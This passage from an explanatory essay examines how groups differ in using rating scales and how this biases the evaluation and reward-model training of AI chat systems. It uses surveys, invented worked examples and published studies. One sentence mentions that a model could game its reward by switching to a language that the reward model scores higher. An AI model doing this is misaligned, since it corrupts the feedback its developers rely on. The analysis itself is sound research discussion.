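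Critics regard the expected difference as an outdated stereotype, and a question that names "most Japanese" could lead people to answer from a stereotype. Heine and colleagues therefore reanalysed data from about 1,700 students who had answered without a named comparison group. Within Canada, students of Asian descent were more interdependent and less independent than students of European descent. Within Japan, students who had never been to a Western country differed in the same way from those who had. The difference between the two countries should have been larger, but Canadians scored higher than Japanese on both independence and interdependence.

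A general habit of agreeing could also raise both Canadian scores. But it would largely cancel out in the gap between the two scores, and that gap did not differ between the countries either. Different reference groups would explain this pattern well, although the differences within each country were small, at about 4% of the variance.

A later preprint, *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, tests the idea on two international surveys in which people rated their own social and economic status. People in richer countries rated themselves considerably higher. This counts against a strict version of the effect, in which people's answers depend only on how they compare with their compatriots, because ratings would then be unrelated to national wealth. The result is compatible with the weaker version that Heine and colleagues hold, in which comparison is one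 of several influences and would only weaken the relation with wealth. The status scale also had labels such as "upper class", which may leave less room for local standards than a question about satisfaction does.

### Contentment with little

In 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, surveyors near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Among the widowers, 45.6% called it "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were a particularly deprived group in health and nutrition. The example, which Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) reproduces, comes from the economist Amartya Sen. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum both argue that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well deprived people are doing. Their argument has roughly these steps:

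1. People adjust what they want and enjoy to what seems possible. In the "sour grapes" version, which the philosopher Jon Elster described, someone who cannot have a thing stops wanting it.
2. Poverty and discrimination reduce what seems possible, so the people who suffer them adjust to less.
3. The adjustment changes how people feel and leaves their condition as it was. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes Sen's description of an undernourished, unsheltered and ill person who has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies".
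4. A person's welfare depends on more than feelings. It also depends on what the person is able to do and be, such as being healthy, educated and free to move about.
5. Two people can therefore be equally satisfied while one has much lower welfare, and policies that aim at satisfaction will tend to preserve the conditions people have adjusted to. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, stresses this bias towards the status quo, especially in the treatment of women.

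The first three steps are claims about psychology, and the evidence for them is mixed. According to LibreTexts, Tania Burchardt analysed people born in Britain in 1970 and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education chose to do so. But David Clark reviewed the question for development studies and found only limited support for the adaptation argument.

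The Calcutta figures also have other possible explanations. The widows may have reserved the word "ill" for something worse than the widowers did, which would be a difference in scale use. They may also have felt that they had no right to complain, or not have known that they were ill. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that richer people in India report more illness than poorer people, although mortality and life expectancy data suggest that richer people are healthier. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports with their diagnostic test results and found that the reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. People who have never had their blood pressure measured can't report that it is high, even if they are discontented.

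The fourth step is a value judgement, which a critic can reject while accepting the first three. If welfare consists in being satisfied, a person who has come to terms with a bad condition is better off than one who still suffers from it. A more modest reply is that felt satisfaction is one good among others, so it is better to be ill and at peace than ill and in despair, whatever produced the peace. Sen can agree with this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that happiness matters in his approach but need not be the only thing that does. Even if the modest reply is right, a high rating can show that someone feels good while giving little evidence about their health.

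Another reply is that many people whose wants seem to have adapted still want something better and have only stopped expecting it. They would take the better option if offered it. Their high ratings would then reflect a low reference point, and we would learn more by actually offering them the better option than by asking another question.

Outsiders can also mistakenly conclude that someone has adapted. The philosopher Serene Khader, whose work LibreTexts summarizes, calls a preference adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose under conditions that work against flourishing, and would probably not have arisen under better ones. Khader warns that observers may attribute to psychology what is due to a lack of options, overlook a trade-off the person has made, or fail to recognize flourishing in an unfamiliar culture. In *Adaptive preferences*, Khader says that treating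 such preferences as a lack of autonomy makes it especially easy to discount what deprived people say about their own lives.

### When the numbers change their meaning

Fabian questions the adaptation argument's assumption that people who report being content are content, arguing that people often redefine the scale as their lives change. Because the scale stops at 10, someone who rates their life 8 and expects it to get better may not want to use up the last two points. They keep answering 8 as their life improves, so the same rating describes a better life each year. Fabian suggests that this could help explain why average life satisfaction in rich countries seldom rises above 8.

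New Zealand admits some Tongan migrants by lottery, and researchers compared winners who had moved with applicants who had lost. Both groups placed themselves on a ten-step ladder from poorest to richest. The winners had substantially higher incomes but put themselves no higher than the losers did. Yet when asked where they had stood in Tonga, the winners chose a position 0.75 steps below their present one. Winning had apparently changed how people answered, perhaps because their new neighbours gave them a new reference point, a new meaning for the steps, or both.

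*What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* reports on interviews with 100 UK residents about how they chose a number for their life satisfaction. Many never used the top of the scale, and major shocks appeared to change what its points meant to them.

*Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft of the same study, describes a woman with severe long COVID who rated her life 7. She had returned to part-time work and could walk her dog for 20 minutes. A 10 would have meant running a local half marathon. In 2019, before the illness, she would also have answered 7 or 8, but she was then running half marathons regularly, and her 9 and 10 were about finishing a PhD. Judged by running alone, her life in 2019 would be a 10 on her present scale. She called the two scales "totally different" and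 said her life was now much less satisfying.

The interviews also include cases of real adaptation. One woman said she had got past most of her grief at not being able to have a child, and was thinking about fostering and taking more risks in her career. Her feelings and plans had changed, along with what she wanted. Her ratings could still look identical to those in the long COVID case.

Critics have other explanations for such findings, and faulty memory is the most obvious. In a German survey, people's recollections of their satisfaction a year earlier correlated at only 0.5 with the ratings they gave at the time. Fabian thinks changes in how people use the scale may be partly responsible, but also reports that ratings correlate at only 0.5 to 0.7 when people answer the same question again within two weeks. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore account for most of the German result.

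Fabian tried to avoid the problem of faulty memory by asking 278 master's students and a representative sample of 1,050 Australians to draw a line showing their life satisfaction over the past ten years. They also rated their current satisfaction and estimated the rating they would have given ten years ago. Faulty memory of the period should distort both the line and the estimate. Yet for 157 people, or 11.8%, the line rose or fell by at least one standard deviation while the two ratings differed by no more than a point. Fabian acknowledges that some of them may just have needed a large improvement to move up one point, so 11.8% is a loose upper limit on the share whose use of the scale changed. Memory could also still explain some of these cases, because people can remember that life was hard without remembering what rating they would have given it.

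A belief that things must have improved can also change how people rate the past. In a 1989 paper, the psychologist Michael Ross described students who took a study-skills course that had no measurable effect. Students who rated their skills 6 out of 10 at the end remembered starting at 4, because they assumed the course had worked. Tongan migrants might downgrade their old position for a similar reason. Fabian replies that such beliefs are often a proper part of judging a life. For example, someone who counts graduating as a 6, getting married as a 7 and buying a house as an 8 needs an idea of progress to answer at all. This is a fair point about goals, but it doesn't help a researcher find out whether a particular improvement took place.

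The difference can be large when someone uses re-rated answers to correct an estimate. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an invented example. A programme raises average satisfaction from 5 to 5.5, and the people it helped later say that their old 5 was really a 3. Correcting for this raises the estimated gain from 0.5 to 2.5 points. The re-rated answers from Ross's students would have supported the same kind of correction, even though their course taught them nothing.

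There is good evidence that scale recalibration happens, but much less that its effect is large. Fabian cites a review of 19 studies of medical patients that found generally small effects, not all in the same direction. The interviews explain how recalibration works but can't show how common it is, because the researchers chose people for variety and few had recently suffered a major shock. The long COVID case also relies on memory, and illness may make an earlier life look better than it felt at the time.

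### Two patients and one answer

Ana and Ben have the same persistent cough, and a chatbot gives them the same mediocre answer. It lists some likely causes and recommends rest, but does not ask about other symptoms. Ana, who can see a doctor tomorrow, rates the answer 4 out of 10, while Ben, who has no doctor, rates it 8.

Part of the four-point gap may reflect a real difference in how much the answer helps. It adds little to what Ana will learn tomorrow, whereas it may be all the medical advice that Ben gets. But Ben may also expect less of medical advice, or give higher numbers to everything. To separate these parts, a researcher could ask both of them to rate the same answer given to a third patient, who can see a doctor in a week. Both could also rate a set of questions that are unrelated to health and have the same true answer for everyone. The ratings below are invented.

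| What Ana and Ben rate | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer each received | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| The same answer, given to the third patient | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Unrelated questions with the same true answer (average) | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Ben's ratings are one point higher even on the unrelated questions, so one point of the gap is scale use. The gap in the third patient's row is two points. Ben's own lack of a doctor should not affect that row, because the patient's needs are the same whoever does the rating, so the second point comes from his lower expectations. The remaining two points of the original gap appear only when Ana and Ben rate their own answers, and they reflect how much more the answer helps Ben, at least as he feels it.

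This subtraction assumes that Ben's generosity adds one point to everything he rates, and that he can judge the third patient's situation without imagining his own. Adaptation is harder to isolate. If Ben has learned to be content with a cough after years without treatment, his contentment may raise only the rating of his own answer, and the increase will appear in the table as benefit.

The closest measurements of such expectations come from human health care. In *Population expectations of primary care quality in 18 countries*, Lewis, Sabwa and colleagues (2026) had 18,312 recent patients rate two short descriptions of a doctor's visit, one of clearly poor care and one of adequate care. The share who rated the poor care fair or better was 16.1% overall and ranged from 6.3% in the United Kingdom to 41.1% in South Korea. After adjustment for other differences, people with the highest incomes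 had about a third lower odds of giving such a lenient rating than those with the lowest. People who had waited an hour or more at their last visit were more lenient, which fits the idea that bad service lowers expectations.

Across the 18 countries, the share of lenient ratings had almost no correlation with health spending per person (−0.15), so national wealth is a poor guide to these standards. Low standards also don't fully explain the lenient ratings. A person with low standards should be lenient about both poor and adequate care, but about two-thirds of the people who rated the poor care fair or better also rated the adequate care below "very good". Some of them still ranked the two correctly, giving the poor care a "fair" and the adequate care a "good". Lewis and colleagues suspect that others were responding to the prescription, which the patient received only in the description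 of poor care. An answer that names a medicine may likewise satisfy chatbot users.

Respondents to an earlier online survey were far more lenient. In *Expectations of healthcare quality* (Roder-DeWan, Gage and colleagues, 2019), 17,996 internet users in 12 low- and middle-income countries rated a vignette in which a nurse politely changes a patient's blood-pressure medicine without measuring the blood pressure or asking about symptoms. Of these users, 53% rated the care good or better. High ratings were more common among people with little schooling and those who had experienced discrimination in health care, as Sen and Nussbaum would expect.

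The largest difference was by self-rated health. People who called their health excellent had about five times the odds of rating the care good or better, compared with people who called it poor. Healthier people may need less from a nurse, but a habit of choosing high answers would produce the same result. The survey had no description of good care and no unrelated questions that could reveal such a habit. Its ratings correspond to the middle row of Ana and Ben's table without the bottom row, so they combine expectations with scale use.

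Even a perfect separation of the gap would show only how much benefit Ben feels. If the answer is wrong, Ana's doctor can correct it tomorrow, but nobody will correct it for Ben. Suppose that a correct answer improves Ben's health by an amount G, a wrong one harms it by L, and the answer is correct with probability p. Compared with no answer, the expected effect on his health is

p·G − (1 − p)·L

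which is positive only if p is greater than L/(G + L). If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the chatbot has to be right more than 75% of the time before Ben can expect to benefit. His 8 would be the same at 60%, because he has no doctor to tell him which kind of answer he got.

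## How do these differences distort the training and evaluation of AI systems?

A developer who knew Ben's situation could interpret his 8 correctly, but companies pool such ratings with millions of others. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that response styles will "inevitably" affect AI models, because developers train and evaluate models on feedback from people whose styles differ. As evidence, it cites studies of how people answer surveys and review products, hotels and restaurants, including the surveys of supermarket shoppers and eleventh-grade students described earlier. None of these studies measured an effect on an AI system. Whether there is one depends on how developers use the ratings, since some differences in scale use cancel out and others can reverse a result.

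### A group with a small stretch counts for less

Suppose that the same people rate two systems, X and Y, and that everyone within a group has the same shift b and stretch a. If w is a group's share of the raters, the formula r = b + a·s gives

average rating of X − average rating of Y = sum over groups of w·a·(s_X − s_Y)

In a comparison of two systems, the shift cancels, because a group that adds a point to every rating adds it to both systems. The stretch remains and multiplies the group's share of the raters, so a group with a stretch of 0.5 has the same influence on the result as a group half its size with a stretch of 1.

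In this invented example, groups A and B are equal in size and rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10. People in A give a rating r that equals the satisfaction s they feel (r = s), while people in B give ratings closer to the middle of the scale (r = 2.5 + 0.5s).

| | Felt satisfaction: X | Felt satisfaction: Y | Reported rating: X | Reported rating: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 6.5 | 8 | 6.5 |
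| Group B | 4 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.75 |
| Average | 6 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6.125 |

Y satisfies people more on average, but X gets the higher average rating because B's ratings understate its preference for Y. People in B are 2.5 points more satisfied with Y than with X, but rate Y only 1.25 points higher. People in A are 1.5 points more satisfied with X, and their ratings reflect the full difference.

A developer could easily miss this because the two groups' scales agree at 5, so a mediocre system would get the same average from both. Randomly assigning thousands of people from both groups to each system in an A/B test would not help either, because it would only make the estimates of the misleading averages more precise.

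The reversal requires a large difference in stretch, since X wins on reported ratings only if B's stretch is below 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. With a stretch of 0.8, the order would reverse only if B's loss were between 1 and 1.25 times A's gain. Benjamin and colleagues' estimated range of 0.4 to 1.6 is for individuals, and group averages should lie closer together. Modest differences in stretch therefore matter mainly when two systems are nearly tied overall and the groups disagree about them. Near ties are common in development. Nie and colleagues at Meta report that human evaluators preferred each new pre-launch version of the chat model to the previous one in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons.

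Training can build the same imbalance into a system's behaviour. Suppose that A's members like answers of 100 words best and B's members like answers of 400 words best, and that satisfaction falls with the square of the distance from the ideal length, equally fast in both groups. Average felt satisfaction is highest at 250 words. The average rating is highest at

(1·100 + 0.5·400) / (1 + 0.5) = 200 words

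so a model that training optimizes for ratings will write answers closer to A's ideal than to B's.

A small stretch also makes a group's preferences harder to detect. If people make random errors of the same size when they choose a number, detecting a given difference in satisfaction equally reliably takes four times as many ratings from a group with half the stretch. A company that analyses each group separately may therefore miss a real difference in B.

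### When two systems have different users

Group differences in scale use no longer cancel out when different people rate the two systems. Suppose everyone's true satisfaction is 6 with system X and 6.2 with system Y, but people in group B add 1.5 points to every rating. If group B makes up 80% of X's users and only 20% of Y's, X will have an average rating of 7.2 and Y 6.5, even though Y is more satisfying.

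| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from group A | 6 | 6.2 |
| Rating from group B | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Group B's share of users | 80% | 20% |
| Average rating | 7.2 | 6.5 |

Both groups rate Y higher, yet X's average is 0.7 points higher. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The gap between the averages is the real difference plus the shift times the difference in B's share of users:

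(6 − 6.2) + 1.5·(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.7

B's share would have to be only about 13 percentage points higher among X's users to cancel Y's lead.

The same thing can happen to one product over time. If B's share of its users grows from 20% to 50%, its average rating rises by 0.45 points without anyone being more satisfied. If the product spreads to a country where people rate strictly, its average falls. Restaurant ratings also differ in strictness between countries. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) note in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that 3.5 stars often marks a top restaurant on the Japanese site Tabelog, while 4.5 stars is considered ordinary on Google Maps in the United States.

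An A/B test starts with a similar mix of users for both versions, but the users being compared can differ if a measure leaves some people out. Nie and colleagues typically assign 10% of traffic at random to each version and compare the results over a week. One of their two main measures, engagement depth, averages only over users who engaged during that week. If a new version attracts people who would otherwise have stayed away, the two averages no longer describe similar groups. Average satisfaction ratings have the same problem when only some users give ratings and the version they received affects who does.

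### When survey answers are the standard

In some evaluations, people's answers serve as the standard that an AI system should match. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) measures how well language models' answers to survey questions align with those of social groups across Europe. People who choose the ends of the scale can appear badly served by such a test even if the model has no opposing view. If a model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its expected distance from a person who answers x is

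0.25 + (x − 0.5)²

which is 0.25 for someone at the midpoint and 0.5 for someone at either end. A group with many extreme answers will thus get a lower alignment score from a model that answers at random.

The researchers also tested an artificial model that always chooses the exact middle of the scale. Because this model has no opinions, they attribute any difference in its alignment between groups to response style. This inference goes a little too far, since a group with stronger opinions would also answer further from the middle. For two of the real models, a Claude model and a Mistral model, alignment clearly fell as people's answers became more extreme.

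### Thumbs have two thresholds to pass

Whether a reply gets a thumbs-up depends on the user's threshold for approval and on how often the user presses the button when a reply meets it. Groups may differ in both.

Suppose felt satisfaction in groups A and B follows the same bell curve, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. People in A think a reply deserves a thumbs-up if their satisfaction is above 7, and they give one to 4% of such replies. People in B have a threshold of 9 and give a thumbs-up to 2% of the replies above it. A new version of the system then makes everyone half a point more satisfied.

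| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies above the threshold, old version | 25.2% | 2.3% |
| Replies above the threshold, new version | 36.9% | 4.8% |
| Thumbs-up per 1,000 replies, old version | 10.1 | 0.5 |
| Thumbs-up per 1,000 replies, new version | 14.8 | 1.0 |

The improvement is the same for both groups, but A supplies about 90% of the additional thumbs-up if both groups receive equal numbers of replies. Percentage increases mislead in the other direction, because B's thumbs-up more than double while A's rise by 46%. OpenAI looks at aggregate thumbs feedback in its tests before release, so in a case like this it would see mainly A's reaction.

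A threshold also hides any improvement that does not cross it. If a new version raised someone in B from 5 to 8, that person would still not press the button, so a developer who optimizes for thumbs-up would gain nothing from fixing the poor answers that B receives.

Silence also causes a problem in training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitRM*, point out that data such as clicks and copies contain no definite negatives, since a person who did not click may still have liked the reply. Meta counted silence as a negative for P[Love], its model of heart reactions. If hearts worked like the thumbs in the table, A would supply about 96% of the positive examples under the old version, and nearly all the replies that B liked would be labelled as negatives. Raising the share of hearts in the training data, as Meta did, would not change the proportion of hearts that came from A.

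Wang, Pan and colleagues say in *CausalRM* that users are also more likely to react to replies they feel strongly about. Their method estimates how likely a user is to give feedback on a reply and gives more weight to unlikely feedback. This could compensate for B pressing less often, if the estimates distinguish the two groups. It could not correct for B's higher threshold, because a person in B whose satisfaction is 8 never gives a thumbs-up that could be reweighted.

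A reward model can predict reactions accurately and still have all these problems. Han and colleagues used P[Love] to score ten versions of Meta's assistant on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts during A/B tests, which is good evidence that P[Love] predicts hearts across the whole user base. The researchers suggest checking these scores before release to block versions that would receive fewer hearts. But if one group gives most of the hearts, this check will mostly protect that group's satisfaction.

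### How a reward model can learn who is speaking

A reward model's only input is the text of a conversation, but the text often reveals something about the user, such as their language, dialect or interests. When people rate on a scale, the most accurate prediction of a rating is b + a·s, where b and a are the shift and stretch of the likely rater. The reward model can therefore reduce its errors by learning that conversations in one language get higher ratings than conversations in another, even if the replies are equally good.

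A reward model could take the same shortcut with types of use, since Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions at Meta differed between them. Suppose that 90% of reactions to generated images are positive, compared with 60% in romantic role-play, and that both uses receive the same number of reactions. A model that scores conversations only by type of use will rank every image conversation above every role-play conversation. Given one reply that users liked and one that they disliked, it will pick the liked one 70% of the time, counting ties as half, without any information about the quality of the replies.

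A score of 70% could easily be mistaken for real skill. Meta's latest preference model agreed with annotators in 65% to 75% of cases, depending on the data set, though it had the harder task of choosing between replies to the same conversation.

Nie and colleagues report that the reward models trained on user reactions also relied too much on the mood of earlier messages. A user who has been writing warmly is probably more likely to give a thumbs-up, whatever the quality of the last reply, so a model that relies on mood is doing something close to recognizing generous raters.

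Extending this finding from types of use to social groups is an inference, although the survey research makes it plausible. Differences between uses and differences between groups may also overlap, because users choose their own topics. If a group that rates strictly does most of the role-playing, role-play itself will seem to draw strict ratings. Nie and colleagues consider region and language when they select conversations for training, which affects how much of the data each group supplies but not what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from that group means.

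Recognizing a group from its writing seems easy. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine language models questions in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. A simple classifier could identify the dialect from a model's internal states at least 99% of the time. Developers usually build reward models from such language models, so reward models probably have access to the same information.

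The effect of dialect on reward scores is less regular. Yang found that reward models gave higher scores to isolated words found only in African American Vernacular English than to words found only in the standard variety. They often penalized the dialect in complete answers, but this varied with the task and the model. The pattern was clearer in *Rejected Dialects* (2025), where reward models scoring replies to prompts in African American Language (another name for the dialect) generally preferred replies in mainstream English to replies in the dialect. Neither study shows that dialect speakers' use of rating scales caused these differences. Annotators' prejudices or a shortage of text in the dialect could have the same effect.

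Meta's chat model sometimes answered in English when users wrote in Hindi, and its reward model was biased towards English replies to Hindi prompts. Nie and colleagues collected more comparisons to correct the reward model and new examples to train the chat model, which together reduced the share of replies in the wrong language from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. They do not report the source of the bias, which may have had nothing to do with how Hindi speakers rate.

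### When a group's score level affects training

Even if a reward model has learned a group's shift, the shift may not affect the language model. In many training methods, the language model writes several replies to the same prompt, and the update favours those that score higher than the others. If the reward model adds a point because the prompt is in Hindi, every reply gets the same point and the update stays the same. A stretch can affect the update, because scores for a group with a small stretch lie closer together. That group's prompts then change the model less, unless the developer rescales the scores for each prompt.

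A shift does matter if it depends on something the model can change in its reply. For example, Zhou and colleagues warn that a model could earn more reward by switching to a language to which the reward model gives higher scores.

Fixed cut-offs can also distort training. To build one of their training sets, Nie and colleagues generate several replies to each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward, provided it reaches a set threshold. Suppose that a reward model has learned to predict the ratings of groups A and B in the first example, where r = s for A and r = 2.5 + 0.5s for B. With a cut-off of 7, a reply for A qualifies at a satisfaction of 7, but a reply for B needs a satisfaction of 9. B would supply few examples, and only from its best replies. A cut-off of 4 reverses the bias, since replies for B qualify at a satisfaction of 3 and replies for A need 4.

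Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly a fixed cut-off can affect different languages. They used four reward models and four language-model judges to score English prompts and replies, along with professional translations into 22 other languages. On a 1–5 scale, the judges' average scores for the same content differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored among the highest, and Italian, French and Spanish among the lowest.

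The standard test of a reward model does not detect such differences, because it compares two replies in the same language, so any shift in that language's scores cancels out. In the safety part of the test, one reward model picked the better reply in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. With the same cut-off score for both languages, however, it accepted 23% of the English replies and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For example, a reply that went along with a loaded question about free speech causing hate speech was rejected in English but accepted in Ukrainian translation.

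These differences come from the evaluators themselves, and the experiment did not measure how speakers of each language use rating scales. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores, and models gave higher scores when they were less certain, although uncertainty did not explain the whole difference. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that scores were often inconsistent across languages, with some reward models favouring English and another favouring Chinese. It likewise suggests that the mix of languages in a model's original training text may be responsible. The experiments therefore support the claim that a common cut-off treats languages unequally once scores depend on language, but they do not show that human raters' use of scales causes that dependence.

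Score levels can also determine which problems developers work on. Developers commonly train on the prompts with the lowest average reward, assuming the model handles those worst. When Nie and colleagues tried this, romantic and other role-play prompts appeared four times as often as they should have, because the reward model systematically scored longer conversations lower. Their reward model was trained on pairwise comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every reply to one prompt therefore leaves the fit unchanged, so training doesn't make scores comparable between prompts.

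A developer who used the same method with a reward model trained on ratings would neglect people who rate generously, expect little or have adapted to poor service. In looking for low scores, the developer would work on questions like Ana's, because she gave a 4, rather than questions like Ben's, even though only Ben has no doctor.

Nie and colleagues switched to prompts whose replies vary most in score. This removes the effect of a shift, but would not remove the effect of a stretch from a model trained on ratings. If replies vary equally in how well they satisfy groups A and B, B's scores will have only a quarter of the variance of A's, so a developer using this method will select B's prompts less often.

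## What has been measured in AI feedback data?

A direct test of group differences in scale use would need satisfaction ratings of the same AI outputs from people in different groups, and a way to tell strict raters from dissatisfied ones. Public data sets rarely have either. Most contain ratings of how harmful, toxic or good an output is, and few contain ratings of how satisfied the rater was with it.

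Harm and quality ratings are only indirect evidence about scale use. Someone judging whether an image is harmful may be thinking of other people, and raters may disagree about what counts as harm. Surveys have also found that response styles change with the subject of the question, so a person may use a harm scale differently from a satisfaction scale. These ratings are still the best available evidence on how groups of people who rate AI differ.

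### How far apart are the groups?

Among large data sets, PRISM comes closest to measuring satisfaction (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models about topics they chose. They saw replies from up to four models to each opening message and rated every reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the raters did not see. The scores cluster at 1, 50 and 100, and the slider started at 50.

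Kirk and colleagues describe the score differences between demographic groups in PRISM as very minor, and demographic traits also explain little of how its raters use the scale. A later analysis, *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), found one clear difference between groups. Women's and men's scores differed by an estimated 4.2 points, with age, ethnicity and type of conversation held constant. The differences between age groups were below 2 points and could be due to chance. Scores differed more by type of conversation than by gender, with a gap of 6.1 points between controversial conversations and those on any topic the person liked.

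Groups with similar scores may not be equally satisfied, since a group that gets worse answers but rates them generously could end up with an ordinary average. Kirk and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether someone who gives low scores throughout rates strictly or belongs to a community that all the models serve badly.

PRISM's sample may also hide differences between cultures. All participants were English-speaking online workers. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 of them, counts 969 white participants in the original sample but only 122 Black, 121 Hispanic and 95 Asian ones. "Asian" is a broad category for studying rating-scale use, since Harzing's survey found nearly opposite response styles in Japan and India.

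The groups differed more visibly in which models they preferred. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each one outscored another in the same person's ratings. Compared with the overall ranking, one small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. A tendency to score everything higher or lower cancels out in such comparisons, so it cannot explain these movements. Using a narrow part of the slider could have a small effect because it produces more ties, which the researchers defined as scores within five points of each other. Chance and differences in topic are more serious alternative explanations to a real difference in taste. When the researchers drew samples of 100 people at random, almost any of the top ten models could come first.

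Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) controlled the topic better in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies from a common pool of 1,761 exchanges about gender-related subjects. The replies came from a model without safety filtering. Each person rated five exchanges, using a five-point scale to show how much they agreed that the reply was toxic, stereotypically biased, helpful, sensitive and emotionally aware, which produced 27,375 ratings in total.

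| Groups compared | Significant differences in ratings |
|---|---|
| Men and women | Men: toxicity 18% lower, stereotypical bias 20.9% lower |
| Conservatives and liberals | Conservatives: sensitivity 27.9% higher, emotional awareness 27% higher |
| Black and white participants | Black participants: sensitivity 58% higher, emotional awareness 44% higher |
| People aged 51–60 and 18–30 | Older people: helpfulness 40.6% lower |

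The percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they presumably describe the odds of a higher answer and not a difference in average scores.

A general habit of agreeing would not produce this pattern by itself, because it would raise the toxicity ratings as well as the favourable ones. Black participants gave significantly higher ratings only for sensitivity and emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues link this to research suggesting that Black Americans pay closer attention to emotional nuance when they use AI, but closer attention could just as easily lower a rating. Lower expectations of chatbots, or a tendency to agree with favourable statements in particular, would fit the ratings equally well.

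People within each group also disagreed with one another. Within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared by gender, politics and ethnicity, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### Do higher scores mean more harm?

Even if two groups have the same average, one group's scores may follow the severity of harm more closely. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure this in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. They first applied it to the data set from *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which consists of AI-generated images and their prompts. Crowd raters scored each image from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). These raters belonged to 30 groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender, such as Latinx men of Generation Z. Trained raters, whom the researchers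 call experts, followed written guidelines and labelled the images safe or unsafe.

The main measure starts with all the images to which a group gave a certain score s. P(s) is the share of those images that the experts labelled unsafe. If the group's scores track severity, this share should rise with each step from 0 to 4. For each score, the researchers calculate

Y(s) = sum over i from 0 to s − 1 of [P(s) − the highest of P(0), …, P(i)]

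which rewards a rise above the lower scores and penalizes a fall. They add up the values of Y and divide by the largest possible total, which is 6 on this scale. The result is called the monotonic precision area. Four invented groups show how it behaves.

| Group | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | Monotonic precision area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 0.83 |
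| Muddled in the middle | 0% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Balanced | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Strict | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |

The strict group gives every safe image a 0 and every unsafe image at least a 1, so it separates the two perfectly. It still gets a lower result than the balanced group, because its dividing line is lower on the scale. Mishra and colleagues wanted to separate how people use the scale from how they respond to severity, but this measure still depends partly on how strictly a group rates.

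They therefore combine it with the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The strict and balanced groups would both get the maximum of 1 on this second measure.

Measured against the experts' labels, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision area. For East Asian raters as a whole, the share of unsafe images did not rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. The Latinx and East Asian groups still separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the other groups did, and had trouble only with finer differences in severity, at least as the experts' guidelines define it.

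Mishra and colleagues then compared each group's scores with those of all the other crowd raters instead of the experts. They counted an image as harmful if a rater's score reached a given point on the scale, repeated this for each point from 1 to 4, and averaged the results. The Black groups now ranked lowest, both in the steady rise from score to score and in separating more harmful images from less harmful ones.

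Which raters seem to misuse the scale thus depends on whose judgement defines severity. A company would doubt its Latinx and East Asian raters if it screened them against expert guidelines, and its Black raters if it screened them against the majority. Black raters had not stood out against the experts' standard, so their result against the crowd is unlikely to come from a general inability to use a five-point scale. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may miss harms that historically marginalized people perceive, and that the guidelines may cover those harms better, but they did not test this explanation.

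The East Asian result is harder to interpret because the measure can't distinguish between two explanations. It resembles the habit of choosing middle answers that surveys have found in some East Asian countries. If that habit explains the result, scores of 1 to 3 are less informative. The result could also mean that these raters rank moderately harmful images differently from the guidelines.

Mishra and colleagues also analysed 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Measured against other raters' judgments, the increase in toxicity from one score to the next was weaker among raters for whom religion is important and among LGBTQ+ raters. Groups aged 18 to 24 had the best combined results. The comments came from websites where young people are most active, so these raters may have better understood the slang and style of attack. If so, their advantage comes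 from knowing the material and has little to do with how they used the scale.

The researchers warn against using their measures to exclude groups and suggest choosing the most responsive raters within every group instead. This keeps each group represented, but it could narrow the range of views. If raters are judged against expert guidelines, the Latinx raters chosen will tend to be those who already agree with the experts.

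### Telling noise from scale use

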